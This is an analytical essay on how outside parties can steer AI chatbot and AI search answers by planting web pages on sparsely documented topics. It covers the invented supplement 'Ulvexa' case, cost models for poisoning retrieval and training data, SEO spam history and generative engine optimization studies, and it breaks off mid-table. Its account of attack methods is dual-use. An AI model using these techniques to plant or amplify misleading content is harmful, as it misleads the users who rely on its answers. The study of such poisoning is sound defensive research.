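# Why sparsely documented topics are the cheapest targets for steering AI answers

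## How AI systems answer, and what makes a topic sparsely documented

AI chatbots and AI search services draw their answers from the text developers used to train the underlying language model and from web pages the service fetches when someone asks a question. Anyone can publish a web page, so an outside party can try to steer the system toward the answer it wants by placing content where the system will read it or where a developer will collect it for training. Steering seems to take the least effort on sparsely documented topics, which have few relevant, reliable and independent pages. Examples include the history of a village, a small firm, or a product launched last week.

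Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, illustrate the problem with a food supplement that does not exist. A parent asks a web-searching chatbot whether "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. The chatbot searches the web, fetches the most relevant pages and writes a confident reply with a few citations. The seller wrote all of those pages and chose the name because nothing on the web used it. The parent had learned of Ulvexa through a parents' forum, where the seller had claimed that nothing else helped and urged others to look it up for themselves. The scheme's reach is narrow because the paper considers only questions that contain the planted name, not general ones about which supplements are safe for children.

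### From question to answer

A language model can answer many questions without a search, using prior knowledge from its training. It has no prior knowledge of Ulvexa, because no page about it existed when the developer gathered the training text, so the answer depends on what a search returns. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on manually.

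ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries before sending it to a search provider. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. The first query might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After seeing the results, ChatGPT might then search for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names a drug the researcher never mentioned. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar step called query fan-out, in which a question about a lawn full of weeds sets off parallel searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. For a topic like Ulvexa, if the first results all come from the seller, the seller's vocabulary may well shape the follow-up queries.

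Next, the system ranks pages. Google's AI answers use the same core ranking systems as its ordinary search to pick pages from its index, and the model then writes from those pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or grounding. Only a few of the pages found are cited in the answer. In September and October 2025, Guerra and colleagues captured the search logs that ChatGPT's web interface left in the browser while it worked on a benchmark of hard research questions. ChatGPT sent several batches of queries, collected lists of web addresses, took in content from a small share of them and cited fewer still. The sample contained 229 cited pages and 9,358 that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited. Everyday questions probably require much less searching, but the pages are likely narrowed down in a similar way.

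Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, describe the sequence using a scheme from earlier work. A question *q*, together with any information the service has about the user, becomes a set of search queries *q*₁ to *q*ₙ. Each query typically returns the search engine's top *k* pages. The system summarizes those pages, and the model writes its answer from the summaries, giving each sentence a set of citations, which may be empty. A planted page, meaning one published to change the answer, must rank among the top *k* for at least one query, and the model must then use it. On most subjects, other pages compete at both steps, but no others exist under the name Ulvexa, so the seller only has to get the page into the search engine's index.

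Outsiders can put content into two places, the training data and the searched web. Text planted in the training data has to be online before the developer collects it, and the finished model may later repeat it without linking to its source. A page on the searched web can affect answers once a search engine has indexed it, and the answer may cite it. The term data poisoning covers both routes. They overlap, since Google states that its models use public, crawlable pages both to learn patterns and to ground their responses. Mochizuki and Noguchi also distinguish the open web from the closed, curated collections that many RAG systems search, such as a company's own documents. An attacker needs some way into a closed collection, but on the open web, they argue, one should assume that malicious content is always present and ask whether the system picks it up.

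### Data voids

Well before chatbots began to search the web, people working on web search had a name for the gap that the Ulvexa seller exploits. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's search engine Bing coined "data void" in 2018, and *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses it for searches on which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A search for "basketball" returns a practically endless supply of pages, and a random string of letters returns none. The long tail is the very many terms in between, which few people write about or look up.

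An AI system can give a bad answer on a sparsely documented topic even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries in its search results, gave an odd reply to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" According to Google's account of the episode, *AI Overviews*, practically nobody had asked this before and hardly any page took the question seriously. One page that did address it was a satirical piece that a geological software firm had republished on its website, and the summary linked to it.

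In the expanded 2019 version of *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd sorted such gaps into five kinds. Breaking news opens a void when many people suddenly search for a name that few had searched for before. Hardly anyone looked up Sutherland Springs, Texas, until a gunman attacked a church there on 5 November 2017. Within hours, people posting on Twitter and Reddit had linked first the town and then the gunman to the left-wing label "Antifa". Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators spread after posting their own material online. After the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, conspiracy forums spread "crisis actors" as a name for survivors and parents, and the phrase reached national news six years later, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe. The phrase had earlier meant people who play victims in emergency drills, as EC, Copeland and colleagues (2020) point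 out in *Filling the Data Void*.

Outdated terms leave a gap because writers stop using them before searchers do. Activists and institutions used to supply most of the pages on "social justice", and as they moved on, hostile writers filled the gap with pages about "social justice warriors". With fragmented concepts, two phrasings of the same subject lead to separate sets of pages, as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" did during the scandal of summer 2018. Problematic queries contain a false or loaded premise. Searches for "Did the Holocaust happen?" have returned deniers' pages because reliable sources seldom address the question in that form.

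Search companies cannot fix all of these equally well. A search engine can reorder existing pages, but it does not write missing ones. Golebiewski and boyd consider problematic queries and forgotten terms much easier to deal with than strategic terms or breaking news, in passages from the longer edition that Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) reproduces.

### Nothing, nothing reliable, or the wrong words

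The phrase "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic" covers several situations. There may be no pages on the subject, there may be pages but few reliable ones, or there may be good pages that use different words from the question. Four ordinary cases show how easily one situation can be mistaken for another.

An invented term starts with no sources. Before publishing any test pages, Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT about 23 of their 56 made-up topics. For 17 of them, it correctly replied that there was no such thing. For the other six, it linked the question to a real concept, and three of those replies contained unsupported claims. The danger begins with the first page, which gives the topic a single, bad source. But even a term with no sources can be hard to capture if enough people compete for it. In 2004 the organisers of a contest announced a phrase found nowhere on the web,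 "nigritude ultramarine", and challenged search specialists to reach the top of Google's results for it. With no honest sources to outrank, the contestants competed only with one another. A blogger, Anil Dash, beat them all with a single post that many readers linked to, and according to Nieman Lab it still ranked first in 2019.

Even a village usually has web pages about it. When Golebiewski and boyd searched for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results. The front page consisted mostly of weather, property and directory entries that software generates for every town in the country, with a few links to Wikipedia, news stories and court records. Despite the large result count, these pages are enough to answer a question about tomorrow's weather but offer almost nothing on the village's history. That history may still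 exist on paper. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd identifies knowledge that is not in public, machine-readable form as a distinct kind of ignorance. A chatbot that searches the web cannot tell whether a history is in a county archive or was never written.

Small companies often come close to the Ulvexa situation without any ill intent. As boyd notes, new brands commonly look for a web address and a search term that nobody else uses. The company's own site is then the main source on the company. The site is a good source for opening hours, but the company has an interest in claiming that its product works, so that topic counts as sparsely documented until a customer, a journalist or a regulator writes something independent. Whether a topic is sparsely documented therefore depends on the question as much as on the subject.

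Some good information is usually available in the first hour of a news event, but a reliable page on a particular rumour often isn't. EC and colleagues spoke to breaking-news reporters and compared search interest with press coverage. Newsrooms may publish something within 20 minutes, and for every term they charted, some mainstream coverage came before the peak in searches. They describe the early hours as a mixture of good information and garbage. The *Washington Post* and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa story about Sutherland Springs hours or even days after search interest had died down, although the *San Antonio Express* and a few blogs were quicker. Such gaps close as reporting catches up, but gaps in coverage of a village or a small firm may last for years.

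Sometimes good material on a topic exists, but under different words from the ones the user types. AI systems ought to handle this better than older search engines did. Google tells website owners that its systems understand synonyms and general meaning, so a page need not repeat the searcher's exact phrase, and query rewriting can add the usual term when the user leaves it out. Someone who asks about "dual-proof login", a label that Guerra and colleagues made up, should still find pages on two-factor authentication, but only if the system recognises the phrase as another name for it. If the system treats the phrase as a separate topic, the pages that use it have no competition. Language can have a similar effect, because a subject covered thoroughly in English may have very little coverage in Gaelic or Finnish.

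### What one written answer leaves out

A ranked list of search results lets readers see the state of the evidence. Anyone who searched for Harrold-Oklaunion could see that the results page had little on it. Guerra and colleagues observe that the list for a sparsely documented topic shows an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums, and that the absence of reputable names is a warning. An AI answer replaces the list with a few well-formed paragraphs, which can look the same whether they draw on two hundred pages or one.

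The old lists of search results had flaws too. Search engines at the time never displayed the message "there is not enough information here", boyd recalls; their designers built them to return something. Fewer than 3 per cent of Bing queries led anyone to the next page of results. Search pages also cut off the end of a *Newsweek* headline about the Sutherland Springs killings, so the lists showed the claim that Antifa was responsible but not its attribution to "Far-Right Media".

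AI answers include links, and in May 2026 Google announced changes that make outbound links more visible and give readers more context before they click, according to PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026). OpenAI tells users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect and that they should open them. But a citation only identifies a page the system used. The parent can't learn from it how many other pages the search found, whether one person wrote them all, or that no doctor or regulator has mentioned the product. Some of this information is already on the user's machine. The logs that Guerra and colleagues captured included the queries and the retrieved addresses, none of which ChatGPT's interface displayed.

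### The claim to be tested

All this suggests that the fewer honest sources a topic has, the less effort it takes to change an AI system's answer about it. An honest source here is a page on the topic that nobody published to manipulate, and effort includes the number of planted pages, the standing of the sites that carry them, and time. Golebiewski and boyd made a similar claim about search engines when they wrote that a little optimisation would put a new website on the front page for Harrold-Oklaunion. Sadeghi (2025) extends the claim to chatbots in *AI and Data Voids*, arguing that even a handful of unreliable sources can disproportionately shape answers on niche topics. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, a company that tests chatbots on false news claims. When its analysts asked ten leading chatbots about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which news organisations had covered in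 many languages, nine correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. But several of the same chatbots repeated obscure false claims that Ukrainian officials had bought villas and yachts with Western aid.

The contrast is suggestive, but the two subjects differ in more than their number of honest pages. Models also learned far more about Bucha in training, and fact-checkers had worked on it for years. Guerra and colleagues left well-documented topics out of their experiment for a related reason. Success already varied so much between voids that a comparison with other topics would have mixed up the effect of the topic with the effect of the void. A clean test would vary only the number of honest pages about a single topic.

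## Why fewer sources should make an answer cheaper to change

The following cost model uses simple arithmetic to show why each honest page should raise the price of changing an AI system's answer, and where that reasoning may fail. The model is only an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to a real system.

### A small cost model

Suppose an AI system reads *n* honest pages that contradict a false claim and *m* planted pages that support it. Every page carries the same weight, *w*. Whatever the language model learned in training counts against the claim with weight *b*, which is zero if it learned nothing relevant. If the system adds up the weights and sides with the heavier total, the planted answer wins when

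*m*·*w* > *n*·*w* + *b*, which is the same as *m* > *n* + *b*/*w*.

The system will not find and read every page an attacker publishes. If it reads only half of them, the attacker has to publish two for each one that counts:

cost = *m* × price of a page ÷ chance that the system finds and reads it.

One dollar a page is a realistic price. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) paid a marketing vendor $14 and received 13 public posts. The following three cases assume that price and a one-in-two chance that the system reads a page.

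| Topic | Honest pages read (*n*) | Prior knowledge, in pages (*b*/*w*) | Planted pages needed (*m*) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented term | 0 | 0 | 1 | $2 |
| Local business | 3 | 0 | 4 | $8 |
| Famous event | 30 | 20 | 51 | $102 |

The famous event costs 51 times as much as the invented term, but $102 is still an implausibly low price for changing what an AI system says about it. The estimate is too low because it gives a planted page a one-in-two chance of appearing in the results for either topic, even though a page about a famous event competes with thousands of others. If its chance falls to one in a hundred, the cost rises to $5,100. Honest pages therefore probably protect an answer both by keeping most planted pages out of the results and by outweighing the ones the system reads.

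The price of a page and the chance that the system reads it are also linked, since established websites are scarcer and more expensive to use, as Guerra and colleagues note. A $1 post with a 1 per cent chance of being read costs an average of $100 for each page that the system reads, while a $50 placement with an 80 per cent chance costs $62.50. Buying the cheapest pages may therefore not be the cheapest way to attack, and spending more doesn't help if the chance is zero.

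### A limit on the pages read

The cost model so far leaves out the limit, *k*, on how many pages a system reads. Once honest and planted pages together exceed *k*, each planted page the system reads displaces an honest one, and the condition becomes *m* > (*k* + *b*/*w*)/2. With a limit of ten pages and no prior knowledge, six planted pages are enough to change the answer whether the web holds 30 honest pages or 3,000. Without the limit, 30 honest pages would have required 31 planted ones. The invented term and the local business need the same number of planted pages as before, because all their pages fit within ten.

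A limit removes much of the advantage that a well-documented topic gets from having more pages. The attacker still has to take six of the ten places from pages that already rank well, so the extra honest pages now help mainly by making those places harder to win.

The model's prior knowledge matters more when the number of places for pages is limited. In the famous-event case, that knowledge counts as much as 20 pages, so the attacker would need 16 places, but there are only ten. An event after the model's training may have just as many honest pages, but the model has no prior knowledge of it to offset the attacker's pages.

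Real limits vary widely. When Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search services in March 2026, Qwen gave about 6.5 citations per question, ChatGPT 12.6 and Grok 52. Citation counts are a rough proxy for these limits, because ChatGPT retrieves far more pages than it cites. If we take the counts at face value and assume no prior knowledge, an attacker on a crowded topic would need four places on Qwen and 27 on Grok.

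### Which pages count, and for how much

An honest page counts towards *n* only if it bears on the claim. So *n* may be zero for a false story about Harrold-Oklaunion's history, despite the long list of results, or for an obscure rumour about a famous subject such as the war in Ukraine.

Pages don't carry equal weight either. According to *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), web pages written to influence a language model let unknown providers compete with reputable brands that ranked much higher in ordinary search. If one planted page weighs as much as four genuine ones, a single planted page is enough to change the answer about the local business. Language models also read the retrieved pages together. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, points out that one manipulated page can change how the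 model interprets the others, an effect that adding up the weights of individual pages cannot capture.

The choice of website seems to matter at least as much as the number of posts. Liu and colleagues wrote a pair of matched articles about each of five niche locations, placing one on a site AI services often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site surfaced first in all five pairs. On the other sites, the best result took 20 posts, and one self-hosted blog had no citation within a week, even with 40. These results do not separate a page's weight from its chance of turning up in a search, so they cannot be used to estimate *w*.

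Counting pages also treats copies as independent evidence. Statisticians have a standard correction for observations that partly repeat one another. If the correlation between any two is *ρ*, then *m* of them count as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of one half, ten planted pages count as about 1.8 independent pages, and any number of them would count as fewer than two. A system that made this correction would never let such pages outweigh three independent honest ones. The correction also applies to honest pages, so three directory entries that draw on the same database may count as only one.

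Liu and colleagues found diminishing returns when they published between one and 20 articles on the same site. Twenty articles brought 128 citations, 5.3 times the 24 that a single article brought. But they used a different invented topic for each number of articles, and an answer has room for only so many citations, so the services may not have been giving copies less weight.

### Simulated contests over an empty topic

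In *Data Void Exploits*, Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024) simulated honest publishers trying to counter disinformation. A "disinformer" and a "mitigator" each add one page per turn from a fixed stock, and each tries to rank above the other. The researchers used Wikipedia as a stand-in for the web. They chose four pairs of opposing articles, such as rationalism and empiricism, and arbitrarily labelled one of each pair disinformation. Each side's stock contained the pages that linked to its own article but not to its opponent's. The researchers created the void by removing both stocks from the collection.

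A page's score was the average of its relevance to a set of keywords and its PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the network of links. Each side's effect was the sum of 1/rank over its pages, so first place counted for nearly as much as the next three places combined. With all pages included, the side with fewer pages had the larger effect in all four pairings, whereas weighting every page equally would have predicted the opposite. Keynesian economics beat classical economics with 90 pages against 240, and rationalism beat empiricism with 58 against 117.

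The order of publication also mattered. Playing the pages with the highest PageRank first beat the other strategies 95 per cent of the time in the first half of a run. This strategy could not make up for a weaker stock of pages, and the disinformer eventually won three of the four contests. It also cost more at the start, though the simulation probably understates how much more, because its cost formula, *e* raised to the power of a PageRank between 0 and 1, makes the most expensive page at most 2.7 times as expensive as the cheapest.

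In a second simulation, the two sides added entries to a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that search engines use to answer questions directly. They competed, for example, over whether *Argo* or *The Town* should rank higher among films directed by Ben Affleck. When the mitigator had the weaker facts, it could barely overtake its opponent under any strategy.

Mannino and colleagues also reconstructed a real case. Little was online about Nellie Ohr until mid-2017, when a conspiracy theory tied her to the investigation of Donald Trump's links with Russia. Google's results gradually filled with pages that used her name to discredit the investigation, and then with corrections. The two sides took turns ranking higher for about two years before the ranking settled. Corrections ranked highest when mainstream media took up the story. The researchers then replayed the case with 13 of the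 hostile pages and 19 of the corrections. The actual publication order of the corrections did about as well as a random one, but publishing the most prominent first would have kept them ahead for longer at the start.

All the simulated contests begin with an emptied topic, so they show how such a topic fills up but not whether it is easier to capture than a crowded one.

### Cheap is not the same as profitable

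An attack that costs $2 can still lose money if nobody asks the question. In February 2018, Golebiewski and boyd found only a very small number of Bing searches for Harrold-Oklaunion, most likely their own. Attacking the famous topic may even cost less per answer. If an obscure topic draws five questions a month, a $2 attack costs 40 cents per answer in the first month. If the famous event draws 100,000, the $5,100 attack costs about five cents per answer, also in the first month.

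Some attackers create the demand themselves. Golebiewski and boyd describe how someone could build a website about the town and get people to search for its name by mentioning it on talk radio. Guerra and colleagues describe speakers who urged evangelical church groups to look up a tax bill for themselves instead of trusting mainstream coverage. Such campaigns take time and money that the cost model leaves out, and they could easily cost more than the pages. They may also require more pages than it takes to win one answer. In the 2024 essay for Data & Society, boyd recalls that the people building up novel terms created a whole "ecology" around each term rather than steering readers to a single website.

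Others wait for breaking news to make people search for a topic, as happened after the Sutherland Springs shooting. They have to publish within hours, because searches soon decline and reporters' articles raise *n*.

An attacker can also target many obscure topics at once. If each topic costs $2 and draws five questions a month, targeting a thousand topics costs $2,000 and influences 5,000 answers a month. This makes sense only if software does most of the writing and the same false claim or product suits many topics.

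Finally, an attacker may need very few readers. Someone who wants to ruin a job applicant's chances has to mislead only one employer. Even a rarely searched phrase can do great harm, as Golebiewski and boyd show with the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church in 2015. In his manifesto, he traced his radicalization to a Google search for "black on white crime", a phrase that hardly any websites outside white supremacist circles used. The first site he came to belonged to a white supremacist group.

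### When rivals can retaliate

Hu models commercial attackers who seek profit. Two sellers of interchangeable products share a market worth 1 in each period. Either can attack by trying to manipulate the AI system's ranking. An attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and if only one seller succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If neither attacks, each earns 1/2. A seller who attacks alone earns 1/2 + *p*/2 − *c* on average, so attacking is profitable in the short run if *c* is less than *p*/2.

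Because *c* is a share of the market, the same dollar cost can be trivial or prohibitive. Hu takes costs of $15, $50 and $450 from earlier experiments and divides them by profits at stake of $1,000 to $100,000. Suppose attacks succeed 80 per cent of the time. A $450 attack then loses money in the $1,000 market, where *c* is 0.45, but pays easily in the $100,000 market, where it is 0.0045. A $15 attack pays whenever the profit at stake exceeds $37.50, and even a small local firm could have that much at stake.

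What may hold the sellers back is fear of retaliation. In Hu's main scenario, one attack leads both sellers to attack forever. When both succeed at once, the AI system's answers get worse and the market shrinks to a fraction *β* of its former value. The sellers refrain if

*δ* ≥ (*p* − 2*c*)/(*p* + (1 − *β*)*p*²),

where *δ* is what a dollar in the next period is worth to them today. With *p* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.4, raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the required *δ* from 0.51 to 0.34. More expensive attacks thus keep even fairly impatient sellers honest.

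Making attacks less reliable can encourage them. Take sellers with a *δ* of 0.6, a *β* of 0.4 and a cost of 0.05. If attacks succeed 90 per cent of the time, *δ* is above the threshold of 0.58 and the sellers refrain. If a new defence cuts the success rate to 60 per cent, the threshold rises to 0.61 and they attack. Two successful attacks now coincide less often, so mutual manipulation does less damage and the prospect of it deters the sellers less. Hu also identifies "futile defense regions", where a cap on the success rate changes nothing because attackers already preferred a lower rate.

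This model has no variable for the number of honest pages. That number would presumably affect *p* and *c*, since a topic with few honest pages should be easier and cheaper to attack. Restraint also requires a rival who can strike back, and the seller of Ulvexa has none. Hu assumes that each rival can see whether the other attacked. Real sellers see only the rankings and the answers, which makes restraint harder to sustain even where rivals exist. A profitable void may still become more expensive over time because rivals move in, as they did in the "nigritude ultramarine" contest. If they promote a different answer, their pages count against the first attacker just as honest pages do.

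### What experiments can check

If experimenters add honest pages that contradict the false claim and change nothing else, the system should give the planted answer less often with each page added. Laboratory retrieval experiments can measure this effect. Adding pages that mention the subject but not the claim should make little difference, unless they push the planted page out of the results. Once the system is reading as many pages as it can, more honest pages should help only if they rank above planted ones.

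A system's prior knowledge should affect its answer independently of the pages it retrieves. Given the same mix of pages, the system should repeat the planted answer more often for a fact it didn't learn in training than for one it did. Planting more pages should also help the attacker, though by less if the pages are obvious copies and the system discounts repetition. Guerra and colleagues planted only one page per topic, leaving the effect of additional pages open. If the system doesn't discount repetition, a rule requiring several sources would stop a single planted page but not a batch of copies.

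For training data, the cost model implies that an attacker must plant more documents about a claim than there are honest ones, however large the rest of the collection is. An attacker would need only a few documents to change answers about an invented phrase, even in a collection of billions, and many more to change answers about a widely discussed fact. If the same small number changed both equally well, scarcity would not make a topic easier to attack through training.

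## Commercial practice, from search spam to generative engine optimization

For about thirty years, people who profit from search rankings have tested something close to the cost model with their own money. They choose their own targets and give up when an attempt stops paying, so their choices are evidence of where manipulation is cheap. But the record probably overrepresents crowded topics, because journalists and search engineers wrote about the cases they noticed, and far more people see a bad result for "dresses" than for a village of 500 people.

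### Repeated words and bought links

Search engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages largely by how often and how prominently they used the words in the query. Website owners responded with keyword stuffing, filling pages with repeated search words, sometimes in white text on a white background. Repetition took almost no effort, so it worked on popular searches as well as rare ones. Popular searches also brought more visitors, so it mattered little at this stage whether a topic had few competing pages. When Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page described their new search engine, Google, in 1998, they noted that only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own page in the top ten results for its name.

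Their remedy, PageRank, scores a page by the links that point to it and gives more credit for links from pages that score highly themselves. In the original formula, a page *A* with links from pages *T*₁ to *T*ₙ has the score

PR(*A*) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × [PR(*T*₁)/C(*T*₁) + … + PR(*T*ₙ)/C(*T*ₙ)],

where C(*T*) is the number of links on page *T*, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. The average page scores about 1, and a page without incoming links scores 0.15. Suppose a spammer builds a link farm of 100 unlinked pages, each with a single link to the same target. Each page passes on 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, which brings the target to 12.9. One link from a well-known page that scores 100 and links to five others would add 17.

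PageRank thus made fake pages a poor substitute for links from established sites, but the number of fake pages a spammer needed still depended on the competition. The spammer in this example needs almost 1,600 farm pages to overtake a page that scores 200, but only three if the best legitimate page on the topic scores 0.5.

Spammers with money still targeted crowded searches. In February 2011 the *New York Times* reported that the retailer J. C. Penney had for months ranked first on Google for "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs", helped by thousands of paid links on unrelated websites. Penney denied any part in placing the links. Google manually demoted the pages after the newspaper presented its findings.

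The "miserable failure" prank needed no budget. In late 2003, bloggers began using those two words as the text of links to the official White House biography of George W. Bush. Google treated the text of a link as a description of the page it led to, so the biography rose to first place in searches for a phrase it did not contain. Hardly any other page was competing for the phrase. In January 2007, Google announced that its improved automatic analysis of links now stopped many of these "Google bombs" from working, and that searches would typically return articles about the prank instead.

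Google's engineers also said they acted mainly because people were mistaking the results for Google's own opinion. They had given the pranks low priority until then because the phrases involved were normally ones that few people searched for. Rare phrases were therefore easy to manipulate partly because Google had little reason to check them. The fix also relied on the prank's fame, since Google could show articles about "miserable failure" only because journalists had written them. It would have no such articles to show for a phrase that nobody had discussed.

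After the "nigritude ultramarine" search-ranking contest of 2004, the German computer magazine *c't* ran a similar one in 2005 for the name of a fictitious trout, "Hommingberger Gepardenforelle". Neither phrase had genuine pages to outrank, so the effort needed to reach first place depended on the other contestants. Anil Dash won the 2004 contest with links from his established readership, an advantage a newcomer could not quickly copy.

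The most systematic evidence from this period comes from *Fashion Crimes*, for which Moore, Leontiadis and Christin collected nine months of measurements on sites that exploited trending search terms to spread malicious software or show advertising. The advertising sites were known as "Made for AdSense", after Google's advertising platform, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Fashion crimes* (2011). Both kinds of site did best on the less popular and less profitable trending terms. This fits the idea that thin competition helps spammers, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because the researchers measured demand for a term, which is only a rough guide to how many honest pages exist.

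### Content farms and the defences against them

Content farms made money by publishing articles on topics where search competition was weak. According to a 2009 profile in *Wired*, Demand Media chose its article titles with software that weighed what people searched for, what advertisers would pay, and what was already online and how well it ranked. The company paid writers about $15 an article and published thousands of items a day. Most of these articles were thin rather than false, so they show that ranking for rare questions was cheap enough to repeat at scale, but not that readers would believe false answers to those questions.

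Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, researchers at Stanford and Yahoo, had already proposed a defence against link farms in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004). They started with fewer than 200 sites that a person had checked and passed trust outwards through links, assuming that good sites seldom link to bad ones. A farm of a million pages gains no trust unless a chain of links connects it to a trusted site, so the spammer has to win or buy a link that is hard to get.

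Trust falls quickly with each link away from a seed site. If a seed site with a trust of 1 links to ten sites, each receives 0.085, and a site three such steps away receives about 0.0006. A village historian's website is likely to be many steps from any seed, if a chain of links reaches it at all. In the researchers' collection of 31 million sites, more than a third had no incoming links from other sites, so TrustRank could not separate the good ones among them from the bad.

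In February 2011, Google responded to content farms with a search change that became known as Panda. By Google's count, it noticeably affected 11.8 per cent of queries in the United States. Panda judged a site partly as a whole, so poor articles could lower the rankings of good ones on the same site. Until then, a farm could publish a weak $15 article without putting its other articles' rankings at risk.

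All of these defences rely on evidence from other people or other pages. If a retired teacher and a hoaxer each publish an unlinked page about the history of Harrold-Oklaunion on a new website with no track record, a search engine has little basis for ranking the honest page higher. If the teacher never publishes, the hoaxer's low score is still the highest available.

When little else distinguishes competing pages, an established domain can cause the wrong one to rank higher. Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. That is reasonable when nothing else is known about the page, but it lets a planted page benefit from the domain's reputation. Google's policies restrict several ways of exploiting this, including buying expired domains. Google gives the example of a casino page on what used to be an elementary school's website.

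A site's reputation may also matter less in AI answers than in lists of links. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) put 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and its Gemini model in December 2025. The two AI products were significantly less likely than ordinary search to draw on popular websites or on government and educational ones. AI Overviews also drew less often on sites that block Google's AI crawler, even though it could still reach their content. Honest publishers that block the crawler may therefore leave even fewer sources competing to shape an answer.

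### The origin of generative engine optimization

Search engine optimization (SEO) means improving a page's rank in search results. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the version for AI answers "generative engine optimization" and created its first benchmark. They assembled 10,000 queries and attached the text of the top five Google results to each. A language model, GPT-3.5, answered each query from its five pages. The researchers then picked one of the pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

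The study's main measure was a page's share of the words in the answer, with less weight for later sentences, so that the last counted a little over a third as much as the first. Without any rewriting, the chosen page had an average share of 19.3 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected with five sources. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2 per cent, a relative gain of 41 per cent. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2 per cent and citing sources to 24.6 per cent, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7 per cent.

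A second test, in which all five pages used the same method at once, produced a much larger figure. When every page added citations, the page Google ranked fifth gained 115.1 per cent and the top page lost 30.3 per cent. Aggarwal and colleagues took this as good news for small publishers, who lack the links that ordinary search rewards. But the gain is relative, so a page that started with 8 per cent of the answer would end up with about 17 per cent, still less than an equal share.

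In the cost model, such rewriting increases a page's weight, *w*, once the system has chosen to read it. The experiment did not test how a page gets into the top five, nor did it vary the number of competitors. A page that is the only source on its topic already supplies the whole answer, so rewriting it gains nothing.

### What later tests found

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies and found few methods that worked generally. In one benchmark, C-SEO Bench, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement, and none of the three were in question answering. The gains also shrank as more pages adopted the same methods. The most reliable factors were a page's relevance to the question and a high position among the pages the model reads.

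Martinez splits the chance of a citation into the chances that the system searches at all, that it then retrieves the page, and that it cites the page once retrieved. In one audit he covers, ChatGPT searched in only about 42 per cent of runs. If, for example, it retrieved a page on a crowded topic in 5 per cent of searches and cited it in 40 per cent of those cases, the page's overall chance of being cited would be 0.42 × 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.8 per cent. Revising the page to raise the last factor by 41 per cent would bring this to 1.2 per cent. If the same page, unrevised, were one of the few on its topic and ChatGPT retrieved it in 80 per cent of searches, the chance would be 13 per cent.

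Rewriting a page can even make it less likely to be retrieved. In SAGEO Arena, another benchmark in the survey, the system searched 171,003 documents instead of receiving a fixed set. Optimizing only the body text reduced a page's average presence in the top 20 results by about 9 per cent and its final citations by about 6 per cent.

The survey also describes a study of 112 start-ups that did not concern manipulation. ChatGPT recognised 99.4 per cent of their products when the question named them, but brought them up 3.3 per cent of the time when the question described only a need or a type of product. For Perplexity, an AI search service, the figures were 94.3 and 8.3 per cent. Young firms face much less competition for their own names than for their product categories. This is a single study of two systems, and including the name in the question also makes the product easier for the model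 to recognise.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested more recent systems. For each of 80 fictional brands, they published six versions of a product with the same specifications and nearly the same price, but different descriptions and reviews. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank the versions from their web addresses. One method, CORE, which repeatedly adjusts the text in response to a model's rankings, took first place for 66 to 76 per cent of brands, compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance.

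That success did not carry over to Claude, which received the text directly and ranked CORE's versions last on average. On ChatGPT, reversing the order of the addresses raised CORE's rate from 73.8 to 93.8 per cent. The researchers had also used ChatGPT's rankings to tune some of CORE's text, which probably inflated its result there. Because they supplied the addresses, the test provides as little evidence as the founding paper about whether pages would be found.

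### Fifteen features of a page

Guerra and colleagues used the search logs they had captured from ChatGPT to study retrieval and citation separately. Each of their 282 benchmark questions came with a list of relevant pages, so they could see which pages ChatGPT found and which it missed. They had ChatGPT label every page for 15 features drawn from earlier work, checked how reliable the labels were, and estimated how each feature related to retrieval and to citation, holding the other 14 constant.

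The table gives odds ratios for eight of the features. A ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high for pages with the feature, and a ratio below 1 means they were lower. An asterisk marks results too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

| Feature of the page | Retrieval | Citation once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| Citations in the text | 1.34 | 1.22 |
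| Summary near the top | 1.00* | 1.32 |
| Clear author, organisation or date | 0.88 | 0.91* |
| Plain-language explanations | 0.94* | 0.53 |
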